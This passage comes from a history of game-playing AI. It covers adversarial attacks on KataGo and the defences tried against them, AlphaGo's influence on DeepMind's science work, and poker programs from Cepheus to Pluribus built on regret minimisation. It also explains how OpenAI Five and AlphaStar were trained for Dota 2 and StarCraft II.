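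The researchers blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, then trained a second adversary, which wins with ordinary captures. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late, and loses the whole ring. The adversary won about 96% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best people. It won 72% when KataGo ran 10 million simulations a move.

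Amateurs easily beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A player who beats a champion is therefore not always strong. The adversary trained by querying a copy of its opponent, which few players can do, but a human expert learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The attack also worked on programs the adversary had never trained against. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and others, in separate work, used a similar method against a replica of AlphaZero and won 65% of games when the replica ran 800 simulations a move.

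Amateurs can learn to defend against the ring in minutes, but KataGo remained vulnerable to a version of it even after extra training. At first, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from hand-written positions with such rings, then added more as Go players found new variants. The updated program defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against it. One, using a larger ring, beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations a move. Another exploited a different flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. This adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 simulations a move.

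Tseng and colleagues also tried a defence that did not need people to write out positions. For nine rounds, an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to beat that adversary. The final KataGo rarely lost to any of the earlier adversaries. Yet a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 simulations a move. It still used a ring, with the stones arranged slightly differently. To a person these variants look alike and are about equally easy to stop, but the program learned to handle each one it trained against without learning what they had in common.

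The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that does not assume patterns are local. The resulting program reached professional level but was beaten by the same kind of attack. The researchers now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions that would expose a mistake they share. They have not shown this directly, but it would explain why several Go programs with excellent records against ordinary opponents had the same weakness.

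*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a way to look for such failures with less computation. Without training an adversary, it collects many different situations that a trained program handles badly. That makes weaknesses easier to find, but someone still has to correct them.

### What AlphaGo led to in science

In March 2026, ten years after the Seoul match, Hassabis credited AlphaGo with opening the way to DeepMind's work in biology, mathematics and computing. He is well placed to know what happened inside the company, but he has an interest in presenting its history as one continuous success. Some details of his account are imprecise. He says AlphaGo played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, but the version that beat Fan Hui used 30 million to train its value network alone. He also says AlphaZero could master any two-player game of perfect information,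 though DeepMind's 2017 results covered only three such games.

AlphaProof is the clearest case of algorithm transfer on his list. It combined language models with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search, and learned to prove mathematical statements written in a formal language. Together with another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Formal proof suits the algorithm because, as in a game, only certain steps are legal and a computer can check whether a proof is complete.

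AlphaTensor, which DeepMind presented in 2022, also belongs here, although Hassabis leaves it out. DeepMind treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a single-player game and used a version of AlphaZero to play it. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites work by Mandhane and colleagues that also took MuZero outside games, applying it to video compression, where a program has to decide how much data to use for each frame. In all these cases, researchers had to turn the problem into moves and a score before the algorithm could start.

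AlphaFold 2, the most important system on the list, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. DeepMind used it to produce structures for 200 million proteins, which more than 3 million researchers have consulted, and Hassabis and John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. It learned mainly from structures that biologists had already determined in the laboratory, and it does not play against itself or use AlphaGo's tree search. Hassabis connects it to AlphaGo on the grounds that Go and protein folding both involve an enormous number of possibilities, but so do many problems that AlphaGo's methods cannot solve.

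AlphaFold 2 did inherit people and confidence from AlphaGo. Hassabis, David Silver and Koray Kavukcuoglu co-wrote both the AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 papers, and Hassabis writes that he knew the moment DeepMind won in Seoul that its technology was ready for science. This may have mattered a great deal, since a company that had just won at Go could more easily justify years of work on proteins. It is hard to say how much, because biologists had been pursuing the problem for 50 years and others were already applying neural networks to it.

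AlphaEvolve falls between these cases. It uses language models to propose changes to computer programs, scores the results with an automatic test that people must write, and builds on the ones that score best. Hassabis compares this to AlphaGo looking for the best move, and reports that AlphaEvolve found a new way of multiplying matrices. In both AlphaGo and AlphaEvolve, a neural network suggests candidates and an automatic test sorts them. But AlphaEvolve's method is closer to evolution than to AlphaZero's training, so it is better evidence that this general approach is useful than that AlphaZero's algorithm transfers.

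Hassabis also says that DeepMind's Gemini models use "some of the techniques" from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and that a system for generating scientific hypotheses draws on AlphaGo's principles of search and reasoning. He does not identify which parts carried over, so these claims are too vague to check.

Go programmers unconnected to DeepMind also deserve part of the credit. They introduced Monte Carlo tree search ten years before the Seoul match, and Silver and colleagues noted in 2016 that it had already led to advances in scheduling, planning and general game playing. These advances are among the best-documented benefits of choosing Go as a target, and they came while programs were still losing to professionals.

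Hassabis calls DeepMind's scientific models highly specialised. He thinks an AI would have to invent a game as good as Go to show the highest form of creativity, and he does not regard move 37 as an example of it.

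## Poker and other games with hidden information, 2007 to 2025

Mathematicians studied poker for its hidden cards and bluffing decades before AI researchers took it up. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) quotes John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, as saying that real life consists of "bluffing, of little tactics of deception", and that his theory was about games of that kind.

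Most poker programs play Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise. In limit hold'em every bet has a fixed size, and the two-player game has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. In no-limit hold'em players may bet any amount up to all their chips, which raises the number of decision points above 10¹⁶⁰, roughly as many as in Go.

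Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind is the larger of two forced bets. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand, and professionals consider a lead of 50 mbb per hand sizeable.

### Why ordinary search fails

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips in the last round and Ann bets another 100. Ben's hand can beat only a bluff. If he calls, he wins 200 chips when Ann is bluffing and loses 100 when she is not. If Ann never bluffs, he loses 100 by calling. If half her bets are bluffs, he gains 50 on average. His cards and the shared cards are the same in both cases, so an evaluation function can't give the position a single score. Its value depends on what Ben believes about Ann's cards, which depends on how she plays all the hands she might have.

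Ann does best against a clever opponent if one in three of these bets is a bluff, because Ben then does equally well on average whether he calls or folds. If she bluffs less often, he does better by always folding, and if she bluffs more often, by always calling. She therefore has to choose her actions at random, in the right proportions.

Brown and Sandholm (2019) show how this makes tree search fail, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses in secret. A search program scores each option as if the opponent will then play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, so all three score zero. The program may therefore play rock every time, and a real opponent would notice and switch to paper.

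The usual goal is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, as long as the rules favour neither side or the players alternate positions. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, playing each option a third of the time.

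A strategy's exploitability is the difference between what an equilibrium strategy would earn and what that strategy earns against its worst possible opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1 point per round. Playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter.

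### Learning from regret

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which researchers introduced in 2007, finds such strategies through self-play. It builds on a simple rule called regret matching. After every round, the program calculates how much more each option would have earned than the one it played, and adds the difference to that option's running total, its regret. In the next round it chooses options in proportion to their positive regrets:

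*p*(*a*) = *R*⁺(*a*) / Σ *R*⁺(*b*), summing over all options *b*

Here *R*⁺ is the regret, or zero if the regret is negative. If no option has a positive regret, the program chooses at random. Suppose it plays rock in round 1 and the opponent plays paper, so the program loses a point. Paper would have tied, a regret of 1, and scissors would have won, a regret of 2. In round 2 it happens to play scissors and loses to rock:

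| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in round 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Regret after round 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probabilities in round 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regret added in round 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total regret | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Probabilities in round 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The probabilities can swing widely from one round to the next as the program reacts to its latest losses. When both players learn this way, the average of their strategies over all rounds approaches the equilibrium.

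In poker, the program keeps a separate set of regrets for every decision point, that is, for each combination of its own cards and what has been revealed so far. It plays a hand against itself, then returns to each decision and calculates what the other actions would have earned, which it can do because it has both players' strategies. The regrets are called "counterfactual" because the program values each action as if it had played to reach that point, then weights the result by how likely the cards and the opponent's play were to lead there. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy again approaches an equilibrium.

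### Cepheus and limit hold'em

In 1997 the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer wrote that it was "unlikely that we will ever be able to" solve full-scale poker. Limit hold'em became a common target in 2006 as the first event of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which drew dozens of research groups and hobbyists. The University of Alberta's program Polaris narrowly lost a match against professionals in 2007 and narrowly won one in 2008.

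Seven years later, Alberta's Cepheus essentially solved the two-player limit game. It used CFR+, a faster variant of CFR that resets negative regrets to zero. An action that has long done badly can then be played again as soon as it proves useful, without first having to offset a large negative total. The program made 1,579 passes through the entire game on 4,800 processor cores, which took 68.5 days and 900 core years. Part of that time was spent computing an average strategy, which Bowling's team later discarded because it was more exploitable than the current one.

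Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand. To decide whether this was small enough, Bowling and colleagues imagined someone who plays the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That makes about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand varies with a standard deviation of about 5,000 mbb, so even after this lifetime an average advantage below

1.64 × 5,000 / √61,000,000 ≈ 1.05 mbb

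would be too small to distinguish from luck with 95% confidence. Like the solution of checkers, this is a weak one. It also showed that the dealer has an advantage of 87.7 to 89.7 mbb per hand, as players had long believed.

Cepheus also let the researchers check how informative competition results had been. Polaris's 2008 version had an exploitability of 235 mbb but lost to Cepheus by only 22. Hyperborean, Alberta's 2009 competition entry, was much more exploitable, at 441 mbb, but lost by only 19. A program could keep improving against its rivals while becoming easier for the right opponent to beat, as KataGo's record in Go later confirmed.

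### DeepStack and Libratus

No-limit hold'em was too large for CFR to traverse even once. Programs instead solved a smaller version, called an abstraction, that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. If an opponent bet $150 and the abstraction included only $100 and $200, the program treated the bet as one of those. In 2015 Claudico, a program of this kind from Carnegie Mellon, lost to four professionals by 91 mbb per hand over 80,000 hands. Tests on other abstraction programs found strategies that beat them by over 3,000 mbb per hand, four times what a player loses by folding every hand.

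DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a program by researchers in Alberta and Prague, searches from the current situation without first solving an abstraction of the whole game. While a value network in Go takes a position and returns one number, DeepStack's takes the shared cards, the size of the pot and the probability of every hand each player might hold, and returns a value for each of those hands. The program runs CFR a limited distance ahead and gets new values from the network on every pass, because the probabilities change as the strategy does.

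"DeepStack: Expert-Level Artificial Intelligence in Heads-Up No-Limit Poker" proved that if the network's error is below ε and CFR runs for *T* passes, the exploitability stays below *k*₁ε + *k*₂/√*T*, where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants for the game. To act in under five seconds on one graphics card, the version that played people considered only a few bet sizes, so the proof does not cover it. Preparing the network's training examples took more than 175 core years on ordinary processors and half a year on a graphics chip.

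In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack, which won by an average of 492 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand. Because luck matters so much in poker, the researchers also calculated an adjusted figure of 486, give or take 40, which removes the estimated effect of the cards and of DeepStack's own random choices. Only 11 players finished the 3,000 hands asked of them, and DeepStack beat 10 of those by a statistically significant margin. The best finisher, Martin Sturc, won chips from the program, but by the adjusted figure he lost slightly.

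Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon, who wrote Claudico's successor Libratus, objected that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in the two-player game and that nobody had shown that DeepStack could beat the best earlier programs. They were rivals, but their criticism is fair. Only the top three players won cash prizes, so a player who fell behind also had little reason to continue. The results show that DeepStack could beat professional poker players, but not that it could beat the best players of the two-player game.

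In January 2017, four specialists in heads-up no-limit poker played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days for a share of $200,000. Libratus won by 147 mbb per hand and beat each of them individually. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm give a probability of 0.0002 for a result this extreme by chance, treating the hands as independent. The hands were not strictly independent, because both sides adapted during the match.

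Libratus first used self-play to solve a simplified version of the game, which gave it an overall strategy called the blueprint. From the third betting round on, it solved the rest of the hand again in more detail, including any opponent bet that the simplified version had left out. To avoid introducing a weakness, it let an imagined opponent choose, for each set of cards the opponent might hold, between playing on against the new strategy and taking what those cards were worth under the blueprint. If the blueprint's values are accurate, a strategy that does well under this condition can't leave the opponent much better off with any cards than under the blueprint.

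In one small version of poker, the unsafe method of solving the end of the hand on its own raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb, while the safe method lowered it to about 10. In another small game, the unsafe method did better, so it is unreliable but not always worse.

A third part of Libratus, the self-improver, ran at night. It took three bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from those in its blueprint, and calculated responses to them. The program thus filled gaps in its own strategy without a person fixing them, but its opponents' bets determined which gaps it filled, and Brown and Sandholm had written the procedure.

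### Pluribus and six players

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player who uses it. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player tries to place a lemonade stand on a ring as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player separately works out one and takes a place in it, the stands will probably be unevenly spaced.

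CFR has no guarantee of finding an equilibrium in such games either. Brown and Sandholm still used it for their six-player program, Pluribus, and judged the program by whether it beat good players. To reduce the computation, they had Pluribus search only a limited distance ahead and assume that each player would then pick one of four strategies: the blueprint, or a version of it that favoured folding, calling or raising. If Pluribus relied too heavily on one action, opponents in the search could exploit this by switching strategies. Before playing its actual hand, Pluribus also computed how it would act with every hand it could be holding.

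In the main test, Pluribus played against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won over $1 million at poker. After an adjustment for luck, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands. In the second test, five copies of Pluribus played against one person, either Darren Elias or Chris Ferguson, and won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands.

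| Program | Form of hold'em | Hands against people | Margin, mbb per hand | Significance | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus (2015) | Two-player limit | None needed for the solution | Exploitability 0.986 | Below the lifetime threshold | 900 core years |
| DeepStack (2017) | Two-player no-limit | 44,852 | 486, adjusted for luck | 95% interval of ±40 | Over 175 core years, half a GPU year |
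| Libratus (2017) | Two-player no-limit | 120,000 | 147 | *p* = 0.0002 | 100 CPUs during the match |
| Pluribus (2019), with five people | Six-player no-limit | 10,000 | 48 | *p* = 0.028 | 12,400 core hours |
| Pluribus (2019), five copies | Six-player no-limit | 10,000 | 32 | *p* = 0.014 | Same blueprint |

The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than for Libratus. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which can only show that the program was winning. A two-tailed test, which also covers the possibility that it was losing, would double the main result's *p* to about 0.056, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Ferguson's loss, taken alone, could easily have been bad luck (*p* = 0.107). But Pluribus came out ahead in both experiments, and together they make it likely that it was the stronger player.

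Pluribus computed its blueprint strategy in eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. It needed only two ordinary processors to play. Cepheus had used more than 600 times as much computing to solve a much smaller game, although it aimed for a near-perfect strategy.

In the *Scientific American* article "Humans Fold", Brown called Pluribus "the final milestone" in poker and said that he and his colleagues would now "close the books" on the game.

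### Uses outside poker and games beyond it

In *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* (2017), Sandholm suggested using Libratus's algorithms in negotiation, cybersecurity, military planning, auctions and medical treatment, among other areas. He and Brown licensed the technology to Strategic Machine, a company in which both had an interest. Scientific American reported in 2019 that this firm and another of Sandholm's might offer Pluribus's methods to business and military clients. The methods could plausibly spread to other fields this way, but a licence is not evidence that anyone has used them successfully.

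The best-known example on the Alberta side is Riczu's claim that Cepheus's technology helped schedule coast guard boats, which is doubtful. Bowling and colleagues mention coast guard patrols as a use of game theory, but they cite a 2011 book, which predates CFR+. They separately cite work that applied CFR to decisions under uncertainty and might one day support medical treatment.

Within games, the methods became more general. AlphaZero had been used for games without hidden information and CFR for games with it. *Student of Games* (2021), by researchers at Google DeepMind and EquiLibre Technologies, a Prague company, describes one algorithm for both kinds, which combines guided search, self-play and game-theoretic reasoning. The researchers tested it in chess, Go, no-limit poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a fugitive whose position they usually can't see. It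 beat the strongest openly available poker program and the best existing program for Scotland Yard. In chess and Go, the researchers claim only "strong performance", whereas AlphaZero had beaten the leading specialised programs. They also proved that the algorithm approaches perfect play as its computing power and the capacity of its network increase.

Stratego tested whether search was still practical when almost everything was hidden. Each player secretly arranges an army and then tries to capture the enemy's flag, learning what the opposing pieces are only by attacking or from how they move. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates that the game has 10⁵³⁵ possible states. DeepStack could list every two-card hand a poker opponent might hold, since there are at most 1,326, but a Stratego army can be arranged in far too many ways to list.

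*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned by self-play without any search. Ordinary self-play can cycle through strategies, as from rock to paper to scissors and back. DeepNash counters this by adjusting the rewards to discourage its strategy from moving far from a reference strategy. Once learning settles, the resulting strategy becomes the new reference and the process repeats. The program won nearly every game against earlier Stratego programs and reached third place among the expert players on the online platform Gravon.

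In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used a simpler method, plain self-play, to train a network for Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. Its only reward was the result of the game. After seven days of training on four graphics chips, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and it stayed at the top of the public rankings for ten weeks. Lisý and Schmid had both worked on DeepStack, but this program won without DeepStack's equilibrium calculations. Its wins do not establish that it is hard to exploit, since Hyperborean's results showed that a program can win matches and still be exploitable.

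### From poker search to reasoning models

Brown later joined OpenAI and worked on o1, an early reasoning model (a language model that does extra computation on a problem before it answers). In talks and interviews, he has presented poker as a precedent for this approach. The evidence differs for different parts of that claim.

In their paper on Libratus, published years before o1, Brown and Sandholm measured how much search improved the program's poker. Using only its precomputed blueprint strategy, Libratus was about even with Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, losing by 8 mbb per hand with a margin of error of 15. With its full search, it won by 63, give or take 28. In a small version of poker, calculating a fresh response to unexpected bets cut exploitability from 1,465 mbb to 119.

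Brown also shares credit for o1 in its launch video and its system card, OpenAI's technical description of the model, according to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. Sequoia Capital names him, Ilge Akkaya and Hunter Lightman among the researchers on Project Strawberry, which led to o1.

The connection between the two depends on his recollection. According to TubeGraph's summary of an interview, he told Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in late 2021 that human-level AI was more than ten years away, mainly because no general method let a model benefit from more computation when it answers. If he remembers the conversation correctly, he was looking for such a method well before o1. But the summary dates from after o1 had succeeded, when it is easy to see earlier work as leading up to it.

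Slides for a 2026 Stanford lecture, written from the viewpoint of the Claudico team, recount how poker researchers competed by building ever larger models, Claudico lost, planning turned out to matter, and Libratus won. The slides then make the same point with AlphaGo Zero. This weakens the case for poker as a separate influence, because anyone who had read about Go in 2017 could have learned that search brought a large improvement. In *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on a lecture by Brown, Liu writes that reasoning models mirror the poker and Go programs but makes no claim about where the idea came from.

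Libratus and reasoning models use techniques that have little in common. Libratus was programmed with the rules, could list every hand its opponent might hold, and ran CFR to approach an equilibrium. A reasoning model works through a problem in text, usually with no list of legal moves and no opponent. Brown may have brought from poker a conviction that extra computation at the moment of decision was worth pursuing. If so, the method carried over through one person's experience, though his colleagues could have reached the same view in other ways.

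Liu points out that a single benchmark score for a reasoning model doesn't show how much computation went into each answer. Likewise, Libratus would have looked no better than its predecessor if its makers had tested only the blueprint.

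## Dota 2 and StarCraft II, 2017 to 2019

Dota 2 and StarCraft II run in real time, so everyone acts at once, whereas in poker Libratus could take its time over a bet while its opponents waited. Players also see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. The programs that OpenAI and DeepMind built for these games relied on what large neural networks had learned beforehand, without searching ahead during a match.

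### Why the laboratories chose these games

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. StarCraft II is usually a contest between two players, who each gather resources, build a base and command an army that can grow to hundreds of units.

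A Dota 2 match lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI's program chose an action 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times a match, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in Go. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions at each decision, depending on the hero. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) gives a figure of about 10²⁶ for StarCraft II.

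OpenAI (2018) hoped that systems able to master such games would be "highly general, with applications outside of games". It also wanted a problem that existing methods could not solve, so that its researchers would have to invent better ones. They expected to need, for example, hierarchical reinforcement learning, which breaks a long task into shorter ones. OpenAI (2019) later reported that they had mainly needed scale.

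DeepMind wrote in *AlphaStar* (2019) that StarCraft had emerged "by consensus" as a grand challenge. The company had helped create that consensus in 2017, when it worked with Blizzard, the game's publisher, to release software that let any researcher connect a program to StarCraft II. In the first results, which Vinyals (2017) reported in *StarCraft II*, programs that trained on the full game made no significant progress.

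Dota 2's publisher, Valve, already offered an interface for writing computer-controlled players, and it later worked with OpenAI on a faster way to read the state of the game. Without such access, OpenAI would have had to render every training game's graphics, which it estimated would take thousands of graphics chips. Both games also had professional players and large audiences. Dota 2's 2019 world championship offered more than $35 million in prizes.

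### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI began with a simpler form of Dota 2 with one hero on each side. In March 2017 its program could beat other programs but played poorly against people. The researchers then varied the heroes' health, speed and other properties at random during training, and the program started to beat people too. In August it beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, one of the world's top players. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the program went from barely matching a strong player to beating top professionals in about a month.

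The team version, OpenAI Five, used one network of about 159 million weights and ran a separate copy for each hero. Most of the weights belonged to a memory that carried information from one moment to the next, so the program could take account of things that were no longer visible.

OpenAI tried several learning methods, and the first to make progress was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which researchers at the laboratory had published in 2017. The network gives each available action a probability and also estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. If an action leads to more reward than the estimate, it has a positive advantage, *A*, and training makes it more likely. If it leads to less, training makes it less likely. The risk is that a few lucky games push the probabilities so far that the program starts to play badly. PPO discourages such jumps by maximising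 the average of

min(*r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*)

Here *r* is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" moves any value outside the two limits to the nearest limit. OpenAI set ε to 0.2. Suppose an action had a probability of 10% and turned out better than expected. Raising the probability to 12% improves the total, but raising it further brings no extra gain until the program has played more games. If the action turned out worse than expected, the same applies to lowering the probability below 8%.

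PPO needs fresh experience, whereas DQN could learn from the same Atari frames many times. When Berner and colleagues used each piece of Dota experience two or three times, early training took about twice as long, so they ran games on at least 80,000 processor cores at once. In less than ten minutes, that many cores would do the 12,400 core hours of computing that went into Pluribus's poker strategy.

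### Rewards and opponents

Rewarding only wins would give the program one signal every 20,000 decisions, so OpenAI's researchers used their own knowledge of the game to add other rewards. A win was worth 5 points, and destroying one of the enemy's barracks was worth 6. A hero lost a point for dying and gained 0.006 for each unit of gold. All rewards except the one for winning shrank to 60% of their value every ten minutes. After half an hour, destroying a barracks was worth about 1.3 points (6 × 0.6³), while a win was still worth 5.

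The researchers also had to decide how far each hero should care about its teammates. They set this with a number they called team spirit, τ:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward

If one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, the average is 2. With a team spirit of 0.3, the first hero receives 7.6 points and the others 0.6 each. With a team spirit of 1, all five receive 2. Low values worked better early in training, when each hero still had to learn which of its own actions were useful. OpenAI raised the value towards 1 as the heroes improved.

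In a small experiment where the reward depended only on winning or losing, the program still learned to beat a hand-written program that could defeat beginners. It learned much more slowly, though, so the list of rewards saved OpenAI the cost of a great deal of practice.

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against earlier ones, because a program that trains only against its latest version can forget how to handle strategies that version no longer uses. OpenAI also changed the game to help the program find strategies it would otherwise have missed. Roshan, a powerful monster, killed the program's heroes so reliably early in training that it would have learned to avoid him permanently. OpenAI gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, so that even weak heroes sometimes won and the program learned that the fight could be worth it.

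Some decisions were never learned. People wrote fixed rules for which items the heroes bought, which abilities they improved, and how they used the courier that delivers items.

### Ten months of training and rebuilding

Valve changes Dota 2 frequently, and OpenAI's researchers also kept changing the network. Retraining from scratch after every change would have taken too long, so they developed techniques they called surgery. When they added a new input, for example, they set its connections to zero, so the network played exactly as before until further training adjusted them. They introduced new actions gradually, starting with a small share of the training games. With more than twenty such operations, they kept one training run going from June 2018 to April 2019. The last major one moved the program to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before its match with the world champions.

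By then OpenAI Five had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2. Updating the network had taken 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 7 × 10²² operations. That figure leaves out the computation used to run the games, and Berner and colleagues estimate that it covers only about 30% of what they spent.

Afterwards, OpenAI trained a new network, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and the code. Rerun needed two months of training instead of ten and about a fifth of the computing, yet it won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. It depended on what the researchers had learned while training OpenAI Five about what the network should see, which actions it should control and how to train it.

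The order in which features were added to the game seems to have mattered. OpenAI Five learned without trouble to play with the Divine Rapier, an item that falls to the ground when its owner dies and that either team can then pick up. But when Rerun had the item available from the beginning, the network got worse. Berner and colleagues suspect the difference arose because they had added the item to the original run only after team spirit had reached 1. They had introduced new features as the engineering allowed, without trying to design a good curriculum, so any benefit from the order was accidental.

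### OpenAI Five's matches

OpenAI Five lost to professional teams in August 2018 and then won every major match it played, according to Berner and colleagues:

| Date | Opponent | Games won by OpenAI Five | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| August 2018, at the world championship | paiN Gaming | 0 | 1 |
| August 2018, at the world championship | A team of Chinese veterans | 0 | 1 |
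| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| April 2019 | OG | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI attributes the change mainly to eight times as much training. OG were the reigning world champions, having won in 2018, but the AI researcher Alex Irpan (2019) pointed out that one ranking site placed them about 11th when they played OpenAI Five. He thought the program could have beaten the higher-ranked teams too with more training.

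The choice of heroes was a more serious limit. Teams normally pick from 117, but these matches allowed only 17 (press reports also give 16 and 18). Before the match, OpenAI spent several weeks training the program with up to 25. It reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new heroes, but was not improving fast enough to reach professional level in time. In a separate test of early training, using 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20%. This suggests that training with a larger pool was possible, but OpenAI never showed champion-level play with one.

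The small pool also made it easier to choose a team. There are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five from 17 heroes, few enough for OpenAI to calculate the program's chance of winning with each pairing. Its software used these chances to pick heroes by minimax, the method Shannon had described for chess. After OG's first choice in the opening game, the software's estimate of OpenAI Five's chances rose from 53% to 65%. OG normally chose from the full set, so the restriction removed most of their options, while OpenAI Five had trained extensively with the heroes that remained.

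OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days, in an event called Arena. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of these games before the end, but OpenAI Five won about 99% of the rest. The 42 losses came against 29 teams. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that these teams won only 24% of their games.

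One team beat the program ten times in a row. According to ONE Esports, the team's players avoided large fights and attacked along different routes at once. They also used invisibility, which the program handled badly, to damage buildings and escape. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the program's hand-written parts were a weakness that further training would not fix, but that the program could learn to deal with invisibility.

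During Arena, players shared what worked while the program stayed the same. Vice quoted one player as saying, "They are not learning, but we humans are." Brockman was right that nobody found a trick that weak players could use easily, as players can against many hand-written programs. But the ten straight wins show that OpenAI Five had weaknesses its two victories over OG had not exposed. The same happened in Go, where an opponent trained to find KataGo's mistakes found some that had not appeared in ordinary games.

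### AlphaStar and its league

DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate people by predicting what human players would do in recorded games. According to *AI and Wargaming* (2020), this alone brought it to Gold, the third of the game's seven leagues. Reinforcement learning then raised it to its final level. During that stage, a second network estimated who was winning and received information about the whole map, including the enemy's hidden units. The network that chose AlphaStar's actions did not receive this information.

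AlphaStar relied on human games for much of what OpenAI's team had supplied through rewards and fixed rules. The order in which it constructed buildings came partly from statistics on human play. Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Curricula through Setter-Solver Interactions*, cite both projects as successes that depended on human help before self-play could take over. They add that the goal of winning stays the same throughout self-play.

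Self-play alone did not work well enough in StarCraft. A simplified version of the game with only three strategies shows why. A player can attack early, defend, or expand the economy fast. Early attack beats fast expansion because the expanding player has few soldiers. Defence beats early attack, and fast expansion beats defence because the expanding player eventually builds a larger army. Two players with the same strategy each win half the time.

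A program that trains only against its latest version may "endlessly chase its own tail", as Yang, Luo and colleagues (2021) write in *Diverse Auto-Curriculum is Critical for Successful Real-World Multiagent Learning Systems*. For example, the first version might attack early. The next learns to defend, the third learns to expand, and the fourth attacks early again. Each version beats the one before it, which looks like progress, but the fourth is no better than the first.

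Playing against older versions helps, but it can hide a weakness. Suppose the program attacks early in 50% of its games, defends in 25% and expands in 25%. Against a group of older versions in which the three strategies are equally common, it wins half its games, and it would do so with any other mixture too. It has no reason to change. But an opponent that always defends beats it 62.5% of the time:

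(0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 0) = 0.625

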